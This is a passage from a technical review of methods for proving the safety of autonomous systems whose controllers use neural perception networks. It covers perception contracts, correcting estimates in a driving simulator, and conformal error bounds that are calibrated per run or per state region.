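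*Abstract Rendering* (2025) instead builds its camera model from a three-dimensional scene. The scene consists of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, called Gaussian splats, which software can fit to photographs. The method bounds every image the scene can produce when the camera's position and orientation are uncertain, and the scene itself may also vary within limits. These limits have a physical meaning that latent variables lack, but a proof would still depend on how closely the model matches the real place.

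### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids modelling the camera. It assigns to each state x a set M(x) of estimates that the controller can tolerate. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and let h(x, c) be the network's estimate in state x under conditions c, such as the weather. The contract has two parts:

- **Conformance:** h(x, c) lies in M(x) for every state x in R and all conditions c under consideration.
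- **Correctness:** f(x, π(y)) lies in R for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x).

If both correctness and conformance hold, a system that starts in R never leaves it. An engineer can prove correctness with ordinary verification tools because it involves no images, but has to test conformance on data.

A contract can be much more permissive than a single error bound. Suppose the one-dimensional loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 2y, where y is the estimate of x, must keep |x| ≤ 1. It tolerates errors of up to 0.1 if the same bound has to hold at every state. The exact requirement is |1.2x − 2y| ≤ 1, which allows any estimate between 0.6x − 0.5 and 0.6x + 0.5. At x = 0, the estimate can be off by 0.5 either way. At x = 1, it can be 0.9 too low but only 0.1 too high. A network that fails the uniform bound may still satisfy this contract.

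*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to a landing aircraft (6 state variables) and a drone that flies through gates (12 state variables). Its algorithm adjusts the contract to the data and the safety requirement, and identifies conditions that could make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator could then prohibit automatic landings in those conditions.

### A driving test with the true state for comparison

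*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract in reverse while the car is driving. Its method computes a set of states that could have produced the perception networks' output, then gives the controller the most dangerous state in the set. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, finds the set after training on about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs. Running it repeatedly on the same output gives a range of possible states.

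The method was tested in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. Each scenario was run with the true state, with the networks' estimates and with corrected estimates. The table shows how many scenarios ended safely.

| Steering controller | True state | Network estimates | Corrected estimates |
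|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Stanley | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Kinematic | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

This is the kind of paired comparison that the previous section called for. All 54 scenarios were safe with the true state, but 45 were unsafe with the networks. All 45 were in fog or rain, and the nine safe ones were in clear weather. Miao and colleagues chose five extreme weather conditions, so the failure rate is not typical of ordinary driving.

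The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average driving time in them by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was at times outside the computed set. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction's success also depended heavily on the controller, even with the same perception networks.

Their safety theorem requires that the set always contain the true state. It also assumes that a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is safe in a less dangerous one. This second assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for a near car is also enough for a distant one. It is harder to justify for the position in the lane, because steering right is safe near the left edge but not near the right edge, and an uncertain estimate may include both positions.

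### The basic conformal bound

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound with a known coverage, which is the probability that the next error stays within the bound. It requires no camera model or assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the recorded errors and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent errors from the same source are exchangeable.

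Suppose an engineer has n recorded errors and is about to observe another. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among all n + 1, if there are no ties. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error is therefore k/(n + 1). Ties can only increase this probability. To get a coverage of at least 1 − α, the engineer chooses

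k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

For example, the engineer collects 199 independent test images, compares each position estimate with the true position and sorts the errors. For 95% coverage, k is 0.95 × 200 = 190. If the 190th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the next error is at most 0.6 metres with probability at least 95%. The bound is the same whether the nine larger errors are 0.7 metres or 7 metres.

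If k is larger than n, the data cannot give a finite bound, so a coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 recorded errors. The stated coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 images, the true coverage of a particular bound would typically be within about three percentage points of 95%.

Coverage is also an average over conditions. If 4% of images are taken in low sun and the network fails on all of them, a bound with 95% coverage can still be valid, but it would be useless for an aircraft landing towards the setting sun.

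### From one image to a whole run

A controller uses many images in a run, and a single error above the bound may invalidate the proof. If the error bound holds with 99.9% probability on each image, the probability that it fails at least once in 200 steps is at most 20%, by the union bound. If the errors were independent, the probability would be 18%. If they all occurred in the same few runs, it could be as low as 0.1%, but how the errors are distributed across runs can't be determined from per-image coverage. In the taxiing case study described earlier, the largest error box that passed covered 99.68% of test images, so the union bound over 200 images would be 64%.

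To reduce the total risk to 5% with a union bound, the engineer would need 99.975% coverage at each step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Recording more images in each run would not reduce the number of runs needed, because images from the same run are not independent.

Calibrating on whole trajectories, as in the earlier example of a Kalman filter's safety margin, avoids this loss. If the engineer takes the largest error from each of 199 independent runs, the 190th smallest of these values bounds every error in a new run of the same length with at least 95% probability. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because each run counts as one data point. A finite bound at this level needs only 19 runs.

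The disadvantage is that the largest error at any moment sets the bound for the whole run. If the error reaches 2 metres in a sharp bend but is usually below 0.2 metres, the proof has to allow for a 2-metre error everywhere.

### Bounds that depend on the state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives each region of the state space its own error bound. It builds on an earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025). The method has four steps.

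1. Divide the state space into M regions. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries on a separate set of runs, favouring low bounds in regions that the system visits often or early.
2. Split the permitted risk α among the regions, so that α₁ + … + α_M = α.
3. For each region, record the largest error that each calibration run had while it was in that region. Apply the conformal formula with risk αᵢ to get a bound ηᵢ.
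4. Compute reachable sets in the usual way, allowing any error of up to ηᵢ while the state is in region i.

A union bound over the regions shows that all the bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever they hold, the true state stays within the computed sets. The union bound is less conservative here because it adds the risks of a few regions instead of hundreds of steps.

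They tested the method on two simulated systems with a target of 95%. In the first, a neural controller drives an underpowered car up a hill and gets the car's position from another network that reads blurred images. In the second, a small racing car turns a corner using LiDAR. They simulated 4,000 runs of each system and kept half for testing. They compared the method with an existing one that calibrates on whole runs but gives each time step its own bound.

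| System | Type of bound | Total size of the reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill car | By time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Hill car | 2 regions | 9.50 | 95.2% | 96 |
| Hill car | 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Racing car | By time step | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 |

For the hill car, seven regions reduced the total size by 21% but took five times as long to compute, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary between regions splits into branches that the tool has to analyse separately. Two regions gave a worse result than the time-based bounds. For the racing car, the total size barely changed, although the region-based proof showed the car staying about 1 cm farther from the wall.

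An earlier proof for the hill car used the true state and covered starting positions from −0.59 to −0.45. Geng, Waite and colleagues started their runs between −0.55 and −0.45 because the controller can be unstable outside that range. They did not test how much of the remaining 29% of the earlier range would fail with image-based estimates, so the difference between the two ranges does not measure how far the true-state proof overstates safety.

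The perception network had not seen blurred images in training, but the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. The results therefore show that a conformal bound can be valid for an inaccurate network, but not that it would remain valid after a change made since calibration.

### When the controller changes the images

Suppose an engineer calibrates a bound with 95% coverage in clear weather, but one in ten later runs takes place in fog. If the bound fails in every foggy run, overall coverage falls to 85.5%. A larger calibration set from clear weather would not help, because the foggy runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

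The controller can cause a similar shift even if the weather stays the same. Suppose a human pilot keeps an aircraft within 2 metres of the centre line during calibration. A neural controller may let it drift 6 metres to one side, where the camera sees the runway from an unfamiliar angle. The estimates get worse, which can make the aircraft drift farther. Geng, Waite and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating with the same controller they verified. Miao and colleagues trained their correction on runs with one controller and tested it with three. This may explain part of the difference between controllers in their results.

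This creates a circular problem if the engineer uses the bound to design the controller, because a new bound leads to a new controller, which visits different states and produces different errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses the same problem for errors in a learned model of the plant. It limits how much each controller update can increase the error and enlarges the conformal bound accordingly. After each update, the method can collect new runs and repeat.

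To adapt this to images, an engineer would need to know how quickly the perception error can grow as the trajectory changes. That is hard to establish for a camera, because moving a few centimetres can bring a reflection or another vehicle into view. Dean and colleagues allow the error bound in their safety filter to depend on the measurement, but even that kind of bound would have to be recalibrated for such images.

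### Why not just count collisions?

If the engineer has to simulate the final controller anyway, counting collisions may give a stronger statistical result than a conformal proof. If none of 1,500 independent runs ends in a collision, the collision rate is below 0.2% with 95% confidence, whereas a conformal proof calibrated for 95% coverage permits a risk of 5% per run.

The conformal proof covers every sequence of errors within the bounds, including sequences that never occurred in the recorded runs. If new lighting makes the errors last longer but not grow larger, the proof still applies, but the collision count no longer does, because persistent errors can do more harm than errors that cancel out.
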